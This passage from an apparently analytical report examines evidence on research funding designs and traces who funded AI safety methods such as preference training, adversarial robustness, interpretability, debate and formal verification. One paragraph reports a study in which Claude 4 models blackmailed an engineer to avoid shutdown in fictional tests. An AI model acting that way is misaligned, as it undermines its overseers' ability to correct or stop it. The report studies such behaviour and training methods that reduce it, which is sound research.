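The study's weakness is that the government didn't choose places at random. It funded the strongest laboratories in technologies that looked important, and some of them might have pulled ahead after 1945 anyway. The similar trends before the war make this less likely but don't rule it out. Gross and Sampat also found that American patenting grew over 50% more than foreign patenting in the most heavily funded technologies, so the gains probably didn't come only from inventors moving between counties.

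### Federal research and the American economy

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) studies the economy as a whole. It reviews the history of every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five major federal agencies, to separate changes made in response to economic conditions from those with other causes. Several measures of innovation rose after increases in non-defence budgets. Business productivity, meaning how much firms produce with a given amount of labour and capital, also rose in the long run.

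The latest version puts the return on non-defence research at 140% to 210%, meaning that each extra dollar of accumulated research adds roughly $1.40 to $2.10 to output every year. A 2024 version credits government-funded research with a fifth of all growth in business productivity since the war, a large share for such a small part of the economy. The estimates depend quite heavily on the method. The original version gave 150% to 300%, according to ITIF (2024), an American technology policy think tank.

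These figures come from the history of one country, the United States, and a few large swings in spending, such as the space race, probably influence them heavily. Many other things changed in the years it took for productivity to respond. The return is also an average over everything the agencies funded, from vaccines to failed experiments, so a funder can't use it to predict the return on one programme.

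Fieldhouse and Mertens found no significant effect of defence research on productivity. According to ITIF, they suggest that its results often take too long to reach the public. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the lasting growth that followed the wartime contracts, which were entirely military in purpose. But the two studies measure different things, and patents can multiply in a few industries without much effect on economy-wide productivity.

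*The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2026) uses its estimates to forecast what the United States would gain from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that authorised large increases in research spending. The forecast depends on Congress providing the money and on research remaining as productive as it was in the past.

### How long the results took

The time from funding to use ranged from months to decades:

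| Study | Result measured | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Howell | Jobs and patents at small energy firms | Jobs rose almost immediately, patents within three years |
| Jacob and Lefgren | Papers by the applicant | Within the five years studied |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Patents citing research from a grant | Within ten years for 20% of grants made in 1980–85, and for nearly 40% of those made in 1991–95 |
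| Gross and Sampat | Patents in funded places and technologies | The lead was still growing in 1970, 25 years after the war |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Business productivity (forecast) | First gains within a few years, reaching 0.2–0.4% after seven years or more |

Important uses took longer to appear and were rarer. Twenty years after funding, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

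Delays like these would be a serious problem in AI. A grant made ten years ago, in December 2016, predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. If AI safety research took as long to become useful as medical research does, most grants made today would produce results too late unless progress in AI slowed a great deal.

AI safety research should move faster than medical research. A new training method needs no animal experiments or clinical trials, researchers usually post their results online before a journal accepts them, and a developer can try an idea as soon as it reads the paper. The firms Howell studied may be a better guide to the speed of applied work, since they were also building and testing prototypes.

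The Second World War showed that research can be very quick in an emergency. The wartime programme helped to produce better radar, mass-produced penicillin and early computers in about five years, but much of this work developed existing ideas. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, and the wartime achievement was to make enough of it to treat an army. In the terms used for AI safety, that was a refinement, though important enough to count as a breakthrough. The programme is therefore weaker evidence that a government can get fundamentally new ideas on a deadline.

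### What carries over to AI safety

A grant's effect depends on what other funding the applicant could get, and this is probably the finding that carries over best to AI safety. A well-known safety researcher whom AISI rejects may well find a charity or an AI company to pay for the same project. A mathematician who has never worked on AI has fewer options, so a grant is more likely to change what that person does. Because rejected finalists may find other funding, comparing them with the Alignment Project's winners could make the programme look less useful than it is.

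Publishing results probably matters in AI safety too. In medicine, most of public funding's effect on patents came from companies using published research, and little came from scientists patenting their own discoveries. Safety methods spread in much the same way, through papers and code. Keeping a grant's results secret, whether for military or commercial reasons, would lose much of this benefit. The drawback of publishing is that companies can also use safety results to make their models more capable.

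The size of these effects does not carry over to AI safety research. NIH served an industry that was already spending heavily to turn discoveries into drugs and could expect to profit from them. The wartime research office had the armed forces as a customer and employed staff to get new devices into production and onto the battlefield. A method that makes a model safer without making it more useful may have no such customer.

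None of these studies counts breakthroughs. The closest measure is approved drugs, since regulators have checked that they work and doctors can prescribe them, but approvals were too rare to allow a precise estimate, even with data on 153,076 grants.

AI safety programmes are far too small for the same methods. If a grant doubled a project's chance of a breakthrough from 1% to 2%, there would still be about a 20% chance of no breakthroughs at all among the Alignment Project's 60 winners and 41 rejected finalists. One breakthrough among the winners and none among the rest could easily be luck. An economist would need about 2,300 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

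## How the design of a grant changes the research it buys

Two funders could spend the same amount and get very different results if one supports a few scientists for years and lets them work on whatever they like, while the other pays for many short projects on topics it has chosen. Most of the evidence on such choices comes from medicine and the US military. It is hard to interpret because a new type of grant can change how people work and also attract different people, and few studies can separate the two effects.

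### Long support for people

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research charity, appoints biologists for several years at a time and lets them decide what to work on. When it reviews them, it asks for their five best papers and a short plan. Anyone who loses the post gets two more years of funding while they look for other support. A grant from the US National Institutes of Health usually lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project and is hard to renew after a failure.

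*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on NIH funding. It had no data on the runners-up for Hughes posts, so it couldn't compare scientists who narrowly won a post with those who narrowly missed one. Instead, it gave the most weight to the prizewinners whose careers had most resembled those of the Hughes scientists, and measured how each group's output changed.

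By this comparison, a Hughes appointment led to 39% more papers and 97% more papers among the most-cited 1%. The Hughes scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of riskier work, since a charity that only picked rising stars should not see more failures. But people who publish 39% more papers will probably have more flops anyway, so the increase is less striking than it looks. Better evidence of risk-taking is that the Hughes scientists moved further from their earlier topics than the prizewinners did, and towards newer ones.

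The study also can't rule out that the Hughes committee recognised people who were about to try something new, in which case some of the later successes would have happened anyway. Hughes scientists also had much more money than NIH grantees and published no more papers per dollar. Even if the appointments did cause the difference, nobody can tell whether their length, the freedom, the money or the expert feedback mattered most.

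In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to isolate the effects of a grant's length and size. They asked American professors how a hypothetical grant would change their research, and randomly varied its amount and duration. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants made them more likely to expand their existing work. Neither length nor size made them more likely to improve the accuracy or reliability of their work.

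All these effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% altered the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, the professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last another year. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant probably matters more for who applies than for what the winners do.

Professors may use a real grant differently from how they predict they would use an imaginary one. A few extra months are also a much smaller change than a Hughes appointment, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. But together they suggest that making grants a little longer is unlikely to make research much bolder.

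Even ordinary project grants can allow researchers to take risks. Azoulay and colleagues describe how the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH awarded the grant anyway, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project, which led to a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. He thought NIH would have ended the funding if the project had failed.

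The Hughes approach is slow, which is a drawback for AI safety. Its scientists pulled ahead of the prizewinners only four or five years after their appointment, so a safety funder who copied it now might see no benefit before 2030. Longer grants might also do less to make safety researchers take risks, because many of them are doctoral students or staff at small non-profits, who have less job security than tenured professors.

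### Open calls and specified topics

A funder must also decide how precisely to describe the research it wants. In its scheme for small firms, the US Air Force runs traditional competitions for specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms can propose any technology they think the Air Force might need. Officials score both kinds of proposal the same way.

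*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from this type of scheme. It compared firms on either side of the cutoff in each competition. An open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the scheme by 11 percentage points, a large increase given the average of about 17% across all the firms. It also raised the chance of getting venture capital by 12 points and a patent by 9 points.

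Traditional awards had no positive effect on any of these, although they were worth about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for open awards. They did increase a firm's chance of winning more awards from the same type of scheme. Some firms seem to rely on such awards for income and sell little to anyone.

The open competitions attracted different firms, which could explain part of the result. About 10% of their applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2% in the traditional competitions. But firms that had previously entered traditional competitions also benefited from open awards, and traditional awards led to more patents when the topic was less specific. Howell and colleagues therefore think openness itself made a difference. A firm may have a useful technology that officials don't know about and so can't ask for.

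Products with a civilian market are more likely to attract patents and venture capital, and a specialised aircraft coating may not have one. Military contracts are a fairer test, because the Air Force can't use a product from the scheme without one, and traditional awards did no better on that measure. The result may still be peculiar to the Air Force. The energy department's competitions for small firms, which Howell studied earlier, also set topics but had large effects. Howell and colleagues point out that those topics were less restrictive and that far more of the winners were new to the scheme.

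Part of the benefit may not carry over to AI safety. A firm with an open award could tell investors that one of the world's largest customers was interested, but NSF and AISI won't buy the methods they fund. A fully open call would also attract people who want to build more capable AI and can describe it as safety research. Most safety funders therefore name a problem and leave the method to the applicant. The Air Force's experience suggests that they should describe the problem in fairly general terms. DARPA's AI Forge, with its list of security problems, is closer to the traditional approach.

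### The price of a change of subject

Safety funders often hope to bring in people from other fields. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction, based on which scientists entered NIH competitions on narrow topics such as childhood brain tumours. NIH set aside $2 million to $3 million for each competition. If scientists enter a small competition close to their own research but ignore a larger one further away, the difference in funding indicates how much more money they would want to make the move.

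Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that it takes about $4 million to get a scientist to change their research by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. Familiarity with the topic also influenced who applied more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose work was most similar to the topic had about 100 times the effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of similarity.

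NIH's targeted competitions changed what the winners worked on. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and on subjects closer to what NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four or five years. Targeted competitions may still be worth the extra cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

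The Alignment Project's largest grants, at £1 million, are well below Myers's $4 million. But a biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, staff and perhaps a new species of animal, while a mathematician who turns to AI safety mostly needs time to read. Getting researchers to move into AI safety therefore probably takes less money, though nobody has measured how much.

People whose skills are already close to what a safety problem needs, such as specialists in proving software correct, should be the cheapest to recruit. Doctoral students are also promising, since they have not yet spent years on another subject. Established scientists from distant fields are likely to be expensive, and some who apply will offer to continue their old research under a new title. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change subject. A safety funder could offer one, perhaps a year's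 salary for retraining, and check five years later whether the recipients were still working on safety.

### How reviewers treat new ideas

Most funders rely on other scientists to judge proposals, and many scientists suspect that these reviewers are too cautious. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) investigated this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The researchers recruited 142 reviewers from among other researchers and sent each one 15 randomly chosen proposals out of 150. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

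Reviewers who worked on something very similar to a proposal scored it about one point lower, out of ten, than reviewers whose work was very different. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so this is strong evidence that expertise makes people harsher. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of the flaws. A ranking based only on the closest experts' scores would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places.

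The makeup of a review panel could easily distort a competition that covers a whole field. If a panel on AI safety has many experts on interpretability and few on theory, the theoretical proposals may get higher marks only because fewer reviewers can see their flaws. A funder can reduce this problem by comparing proposals within each topic before comparing topics.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers marked down the most novel fifth of proposals, although they seemed to like a little novelty. This finding is much weaker. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the researchers had to adjust for other differences between proposals, and had the data to do so for only 689 of the 2,130 reviews. Without the adjustments, the penalty was about a tenth as large and could have been due to chance. The most novel proposals may also have been worse on average. Even if they were, a funder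 looking for a few big successes might want to fund some of them.

Another way to test reviewers is to see whether the projects they prefer turn out better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of about 130,000 funded NIH grants. Among applicants with similar records, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers were therefore not just rewarding well-known applicants.

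Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, the range that matters when money is short. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

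These results are compatible. A small advantage can be unmistakable across 100,000 grants and still be nearly useless for choosing between two good proposals.

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) questions whether this kind of comparison can test reviewers at all. Proposals that NIH turned down have no results to count, and the few that it funded despite worse scores were not typical. NIH also asks applicants to address the reviewers' criticisms before it pays them, so a weak proposal may be a good project by the time the research starts. Lindner and Nakamura worked for the NIH centre that organises the reviews, which gave them a reason to defend the system, but their objection is sound.

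Reviewers can probably recognise a bad proposal, then, but are poor at ranking good ones. The Alignment Project's panel had to rank good proposals when it chose 60 of 101 finalists. IFP, an American think tank, suggests that agencies try giving reviewers "golden tickets", which would let one reviewer put a proposal forward for funding even if the others disagreed. This might help some unusual ideas get funded, though IFP does not present it as a proven reform.

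### Drawing lots among good proposals

If reviewers can't rank good proposals, a funder could choose among them by lottery. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH do this with the best 20%. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already introduced a lottery for one of its schemes.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, uses a lottery for research grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows first reject proposals that aren't good enough, and the grants are then awarded at random among the rest. According to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, about 60% of applicants pass the first stage. Applications have risen from around 600 per round to more than 1,100. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards, funding 19% of applicants.

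The British trial shows that many researchers will enter a lottery, but not yet whether the winners do better or worse research than the applicants a panel would have chosen. A randomised study that Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre describes followed 88 people for an average of 3.8 years, but it was too small to show whether winning a grant affected their later output. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* outlines a more direct test, in which a British medical funder would choose some projects by lottery and others by committee, then compare the benefit to patients.

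Awarding grants by lottery may save applicants time. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a survey in which scientists spent an average of 116 hours on each NSF proposal. At NSF's current success rate, that comes to about 600 hours of writing for every award. Applicants might write less if they only had to show that their idea was sound. But some of the saving disappears if a lottery attracts many more applicants, as the British Academy's seems to have done.

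Some researchers dislike the idea of awarding grants partly by lottery. Davies and Ingram (2025), in *Sceptics and champions*, asked participants in a partial lottery for research culture funding about their views and found worries about fairness and quality. A government may also find it awkward to explain to voters that it chose safety projects at random.

The best argument for a lottery in AI safety funding is that it would make the programme easier to evaluate. If AISI had chosen 60 of its 101 finalists at random, the winners and losers would have differed only by chance. Comparing so few people could not reveal an effect on breakthroughs, but it might show whether a grant keeps people in the field.

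### Programme directors

DARPA goes to the other extreme and relies on the judgement of a single programme director. The argument for this model is that an expert who is free to decide alone can support ideas that a committee would never approve.

Some evidence suggests that directors do this. ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, asks outside experts to review proposals but lets its directors overrule them. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that the directors tended to favour proposals that the experts disagreed on, especially if at least one was enthusiastic, which is roughly what a golden ticket would do.

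It is harder to say whether the resulting research is better. A 2020 paper by Goldstein and other colleagues compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 with several groups of similar firms. The ARPA-E start-ups later produced more patents than any other group. They did better in business than firms that ARPA-E had rejected, but not significantly better than other clean-energy start-ups.

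Selection bias makes this difficult to interpret. A good director chooses firms that are likely to succeed, so the funded firms might have produced more patents than the rejected ones even without the money. Economists can't correct for this by comparing firms on either side of a scoring cutoff, because directors don't have to follow the reviewers' scores. Directors also help design the projects they fund. Some would count this help as part of the model's benefit, but it means the study can't separate the effect of choosing firms well from the effect of managing them well.

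The evidence on DARPA is weaker still, because it consists largely of histories of famous successes such as the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. DARPA has also funded many projects that are now largely forgotten, so these histories don't show how often its directors were right.

The theory behind the Hughes study seems to conflict with DARPA's approach. In Manso's model, people explore more when a funder promises not to drop them after an early failure, even if dropping them would make sense. DARPA's directors are supposed to stop projects that aren't working. A funder could do both by ending the project but continuing to pay the researcher to try something else. ARIA, which works in a similar way to DARPA, has already cancelled a competition in its Safeguarded AI programme. A director can move money quickly when the technology changes, which is valuable in AI. But applicants who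 expect sudden changes may be reluctant to leave a secure job.

### Prizes and payment for results

A prize needs a goal that the funder can state in advance, and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, had an unusually clear one. Teams had to build AI systems that would find and repair security flaws in widely used software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the software, so they knew what the systems should find and could test whether a repair worked.

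In the final, seven teams' systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, which mattered because a system could do well on planted flaws and still be useless on real ones. The winning team received $4 million, and second and third place received $3 million and $1.5 million.

DARPA helped cover the competitors' costs by giving seven small firms $1 million each to take part and each finalist $2 million on reaching the final. A university team or a small company can rarely spend two years on a project in the hope of being paid at the end. Without such help, a prize in AI would mostly attract people who already had plenty of money.

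The contest clearly produced working systems, but it is much less clear how much of the progress was due to the prize. AI companies were making their models better at programming throughout those two years, and some gave the teams access to those models. There was no comparable group of teams working without a prize.

A contest on finding hidden aims in models would be harder to run. An organiser could train a model to have a hidden aim and reward whoever discovered it. But aims that arise by accident might be harder to detect than planted ones, and researchers don't know where to find real examples to check against. Competitors would also have a reason to study the organiser's habits instead of the general problem.

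Payment for results within a grant has a similar weakness. Researchers who must meet milestones to get paid tend to promise things they already know how to do. This is reasonable when the goal is to refine an existing method, such as by halving the cost of a known test. For a new method, the milestone can be to run a decisive experiment, whatever the result.

### Which design suits which research

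The suggestions about AI safety in this table are judgements drawn from other fields, since nobody has compared these designs on safety research itself.

| Design | Research it suits best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long support for people | New methods and theory, from researchers with a strong record | Moderate. Azoulay and colleagues found large effects among elite biologists, but selection may explain some of them |
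| Open call | New methods that the funder has not thought of | Strong for small firms working with the Air Force, weak for academic research |
| Call on a specified topic | Refinement, and neglected problems close to what researchers already do | Mixed. Myers found that such calls change what winners study for a few years, while Howell and colleagues found little benefit for firms |
| Ranking by expert reviewers | Refinement, and rejecting unsound proposals of any kind | Strong that close experts give lower scores, weaker that reviewers penalise novelty |
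| Partial lottery | Small grants for many sound proposals, including unusual ones | Weak. Trials show that people will apply, but not what happens to the research |
| Programme director | New methods that need several teams or frequent changes of plan | Weak. The comparisons are small and open to selection bias |
| Prize | New methods or refinement with a goal that a judge can easily check | Weak. Successful contests rarely have a comparison group |

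## Who paid for the safety methods now in use

Another way to judge research funding is to start from the safety methods developers use and work out who paid for them. Researchers usually name their funders in a paper's acknowledgements. Governments often paid for the early science that companies later turned into safety methods, but there are important exceptions.

### Reinforcement learning and preference training

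In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Its designer needs to know how to score the results but doesn't need to know the right action. Preference training is a form of reinforcement learning that uses human choices between answers to produce the score.

Modern reinforcement learning grew out of a University of Massachusetts Amherst project to test a theory by A. H. Klopf, a US Air Force scientist who thought that living things try to maximise pleasure rather than keep themselves in balance. Andrew Barto recalls in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM) that the Air Force began paying for the work in 1977 and NSF took over later. Barto and Richard Sutton, then a graduate student, had almost complete freedom. They rejected parts of Klopf's theory but kept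 the idea of learning from rewards. In his 1984 thesis, Sutton developed a way for a system to keep correcting its predictions before the final outcome is known, and many systems still use it.

According to Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work*, the Air Force money lasted five years and required little more than a report. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives biologists similarly long, flexible support, but the Air Force had chosen the subject. Other researchers were slow to take an interest, and Barto's early papers had few citations. In Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), he said that at times nobody would fund such an unfashionable topic.

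The best-known paper on preference training, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), appeared 40 years after the first Air Force funding. It acknowledges support from OpenAI and DeepMind and cites earlier academic research, including a 2011 method from a French public laboratory in which an expert ranked a robot's attempts at a task. The companies' main contribution was making the idea work with large neural networks and very little human effort. Christiano and colleagues calculated that 5,000 human judgements took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

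OpenAI used preference training for the language models it released in 2022, including ChatGPT, five years after the 2017 paper and 45 years after the Air Force's first payment.

NSF's *Reinforcement Learning* lists chatbots trained on human feedback among the technologies that grew out of this research. NSF paid for some of the foundations, but it has an interest in claiming credit. The document describes AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, without mentioning that Google's DeepMind built it.

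Governments also paid for some later refinements. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for comparing preference-training methods, received money from the US Navy's research office and NSF. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University introduced a technique that trains directly on human choices, without a separate reward model. They acknowledge a Navy grant among several other funding sources. Developers of open models quickly adopted the technique.

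### Adversarial training and certified robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. In a famous case, tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph made a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Google researchers described such examples in 2013, and a year later showed that training on them made a model harder to fool. Much of the public money for this research came after Google's early work.

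Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed a much stronger form of this training at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Before each training step, an algorithm searches for the small change to each image that most increases the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered images. In symbols, training looks for the settings θ that achieve

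min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of error(θ, x + δ) ]

where x is an image and δ is any change within a fixed limit. NSF, Google and the Sloan Foundation, a private charity, paid for the research. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which used attacks borrowed from other models, had support from the US Army and a Google fellowship.

One of the NSF grants shows how loosely money and results can be connected. The 2017 paper acknowledges this grant, number 1553428, as do *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which explains why the attacks work, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences. The first two digits of the number mean that NSF received the proposal in its 2015 financial year, when Mądry was best known for work on algorithms for network problems. The grant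 still helped pay for his new interest, much as NIH money had paid for the project that Mario Capecchi's reviewers disliked.

Adversarial training makes attacks harder but doesn't prove that none will succeed. Certified robustness provides such a proof for changes below a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made this possible for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that had defeated other certification methods. Their program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If the winning label has a large enough majority, no small change to the original can overturn it. In the simplest version, the guarantee covers any change up to a distance of

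R = σ × z(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and z(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With noise of 0.25 and a 97.7% majority, z is about 2 and R is 0.5.

At a distance of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct, with a guarantee, on 49% of ImageNet test images. This was a real advance, but the distance is very small. An attacker limited to it who changed every colour value in a 224-by-224-pixel image could change each by only about a third of a brightness step, out of 255. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also describes evidence that models lose accuracy as they gain this kind of robustness.

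Public money paid for much of the research that followed. DARPA's GARD programme, on defending AI against deceptive inputs, helped fund *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) and *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023). A DARPA grant also supported work on *Smooth-Reduce* (2022) that a student did as an intern at Bosch, a German engineering company, so where research is done doesn't always show who paid for it.

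Adversarial training has influenced deployed chatbots more than certification has. Developers search for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave and train it to resist them, which applies the same basic idea to text. Public funders therefore supported a new safety method soon after it appeared, but mostly for a problem that is no longer central.

### Interpretability

A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one by one reveals little about what a model is doing. One solution, sparse coding, came from neuroscience. It describes each input as a combination of a few patterns from a large set, called a dictionary. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, had a program learn a dictionary from photographs of natural scenes. The learned patterns resembled those that cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to. The US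 National Institute of Mental Health supported the work.

In 2016 a Princeton University group, partly funded by the NSF, used sparse coding to separate the meanings of words such as "tie". In 2023 Anthropic and a separate group of mostly independent researchers applied the idea to the internal activity of language models. Both trained a second, simpler network to describe this activity using a few "features" at a time, and many of the features matched recognisable ideas. The second group thanked OpenAI for free use of a model and CoreWeave, a cloud company, for computing power.

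In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models, and in September 2025 it used interpretability in its pre-release safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moving from small language models to this assessment took about two years, compared with 27 years to move from photographs to language models. Interpretability may not yet be reliable enough to count as a breakthrough, since DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that such features were worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests.

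### AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate at OpenAI in 2018. Two systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them, for example by tracing a long calculation to the step where they disagree. Each system has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes.

Their proposal drew on the theory of interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. If it can ask the right questions, the checker can verify answers to problems far too hard for it to solve. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, who were interested in cryptography and the limits of computation, introduced such proofs in 1985 with support from NSF and others.

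Work on debate has since moved between private and public employers. Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind, where researchers developed the theory further, and then to AISI, the British government's institute. In a 2024 experiment by researchers at University College London, Anthropic and elsewhere, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 88% of the time after watching two AI systems debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. Most published research on debate still consists of proofs and experiments like this one, so debate is a weaker example of a method in use than preference training.

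### Training on written principles

In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of principles. It then uses the same list to compare pairs of answers, and these comparisons replace many of the human choices in preference training. Anthropic itself paid for the research, and it released its first Claude models to customers in March 2023.

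In a later Anthropic paper, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more such examples lowered it to about 1%.

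A less similar set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well with three million tokens (short pieces of text) as the earlier material did with 28 times as many. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of safety tests. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

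Anthropic began using these methods in its products with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, six months before Kutasov and colleagues published their results. No grant programme could get methods into use that quickly. Academics would also struggle to do this research because many of the experiments started from unfinished versions of Claude that only Anthropic has. A government grant could pay for the same experiments on openly available models, which would show whether the methods work outside Anthropic.

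### seL4 and the helicopter

Formal verification has the most complete funding history of these methods. A proof that software meets its specification covers every possible input, and a small program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof. The method applies to ordinary software, so it can show that an AI agent's program can't read another program's memory, but not that the agent has good intentions.

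seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. A team at NICTA, a research centre funded mainly by the Australian government, completed the main proof in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives its size as 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of the program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work at about 20 person-years. Nearly half of that time went on tools and methods that others could reuse, and the team expected a similar kernel to need about six person-years of proof.

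The original proof covered the C code, so a faulty compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, could still have introduced an error. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) describes a further proof that removed this risk for one type of processor. The proofs rule out attacks that use malformed inputs to take control of the kernel, but they depend on assumptions, such as the hardware working correctly.

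DARPA then tested whether verified software could resist real attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme began in 2012 under Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist. One of its test vehicles was the Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Hired attackers easily took control of the original system. Engineers then rebuilt important parts of it with verified software, including seL4. In 2015 they gave the attackers six weeks and access to one part of the helicopter's computer. The attackers couldn't break out of that part or disturb the flight.

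In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said HACMS had proved that verified software can be meaningfully secure. HACMS is good evidence for this, because the same kind of attackers had succeeded before the change. But six weeks of failed attacks don't show that no attack could succeed, and most of the helicopter's software was still unverified. Dalrymple's praise may also not be entirely impartial, since Fisher was about to become ARIA's chief executive and ARIA is now funding verification tools.

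Australia's national science agency, which had taken over the seL4 team, disbanded it in 2021. Some members founded a company, Proofcraft, to continue the work. In August 2026 it announced a proof that seL4 running on AArch64, a common type of processor, prevents programs from learning information without permission (Proofcraft, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre paid for the proof, so public money was still supporting practical refinements 17 years after the original proof.

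### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the cost of expert labour kept formal verification out of most software projects. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) argued that AI would change this. AI models sometimes invent things, but this matters less in a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again.

In February 2026 Theorem, an American start-up, reported that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another with about two person-days of human effort. Theorem estimated that people would have needed 2.75 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger result from October 2026, in which Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

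The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Claude turned them into mathematical statements about every input below a certain size and proved those statements, sometimes after repairing bugs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points in software libraries and all inputs under 64 megabytes, and the project took a few weeks.

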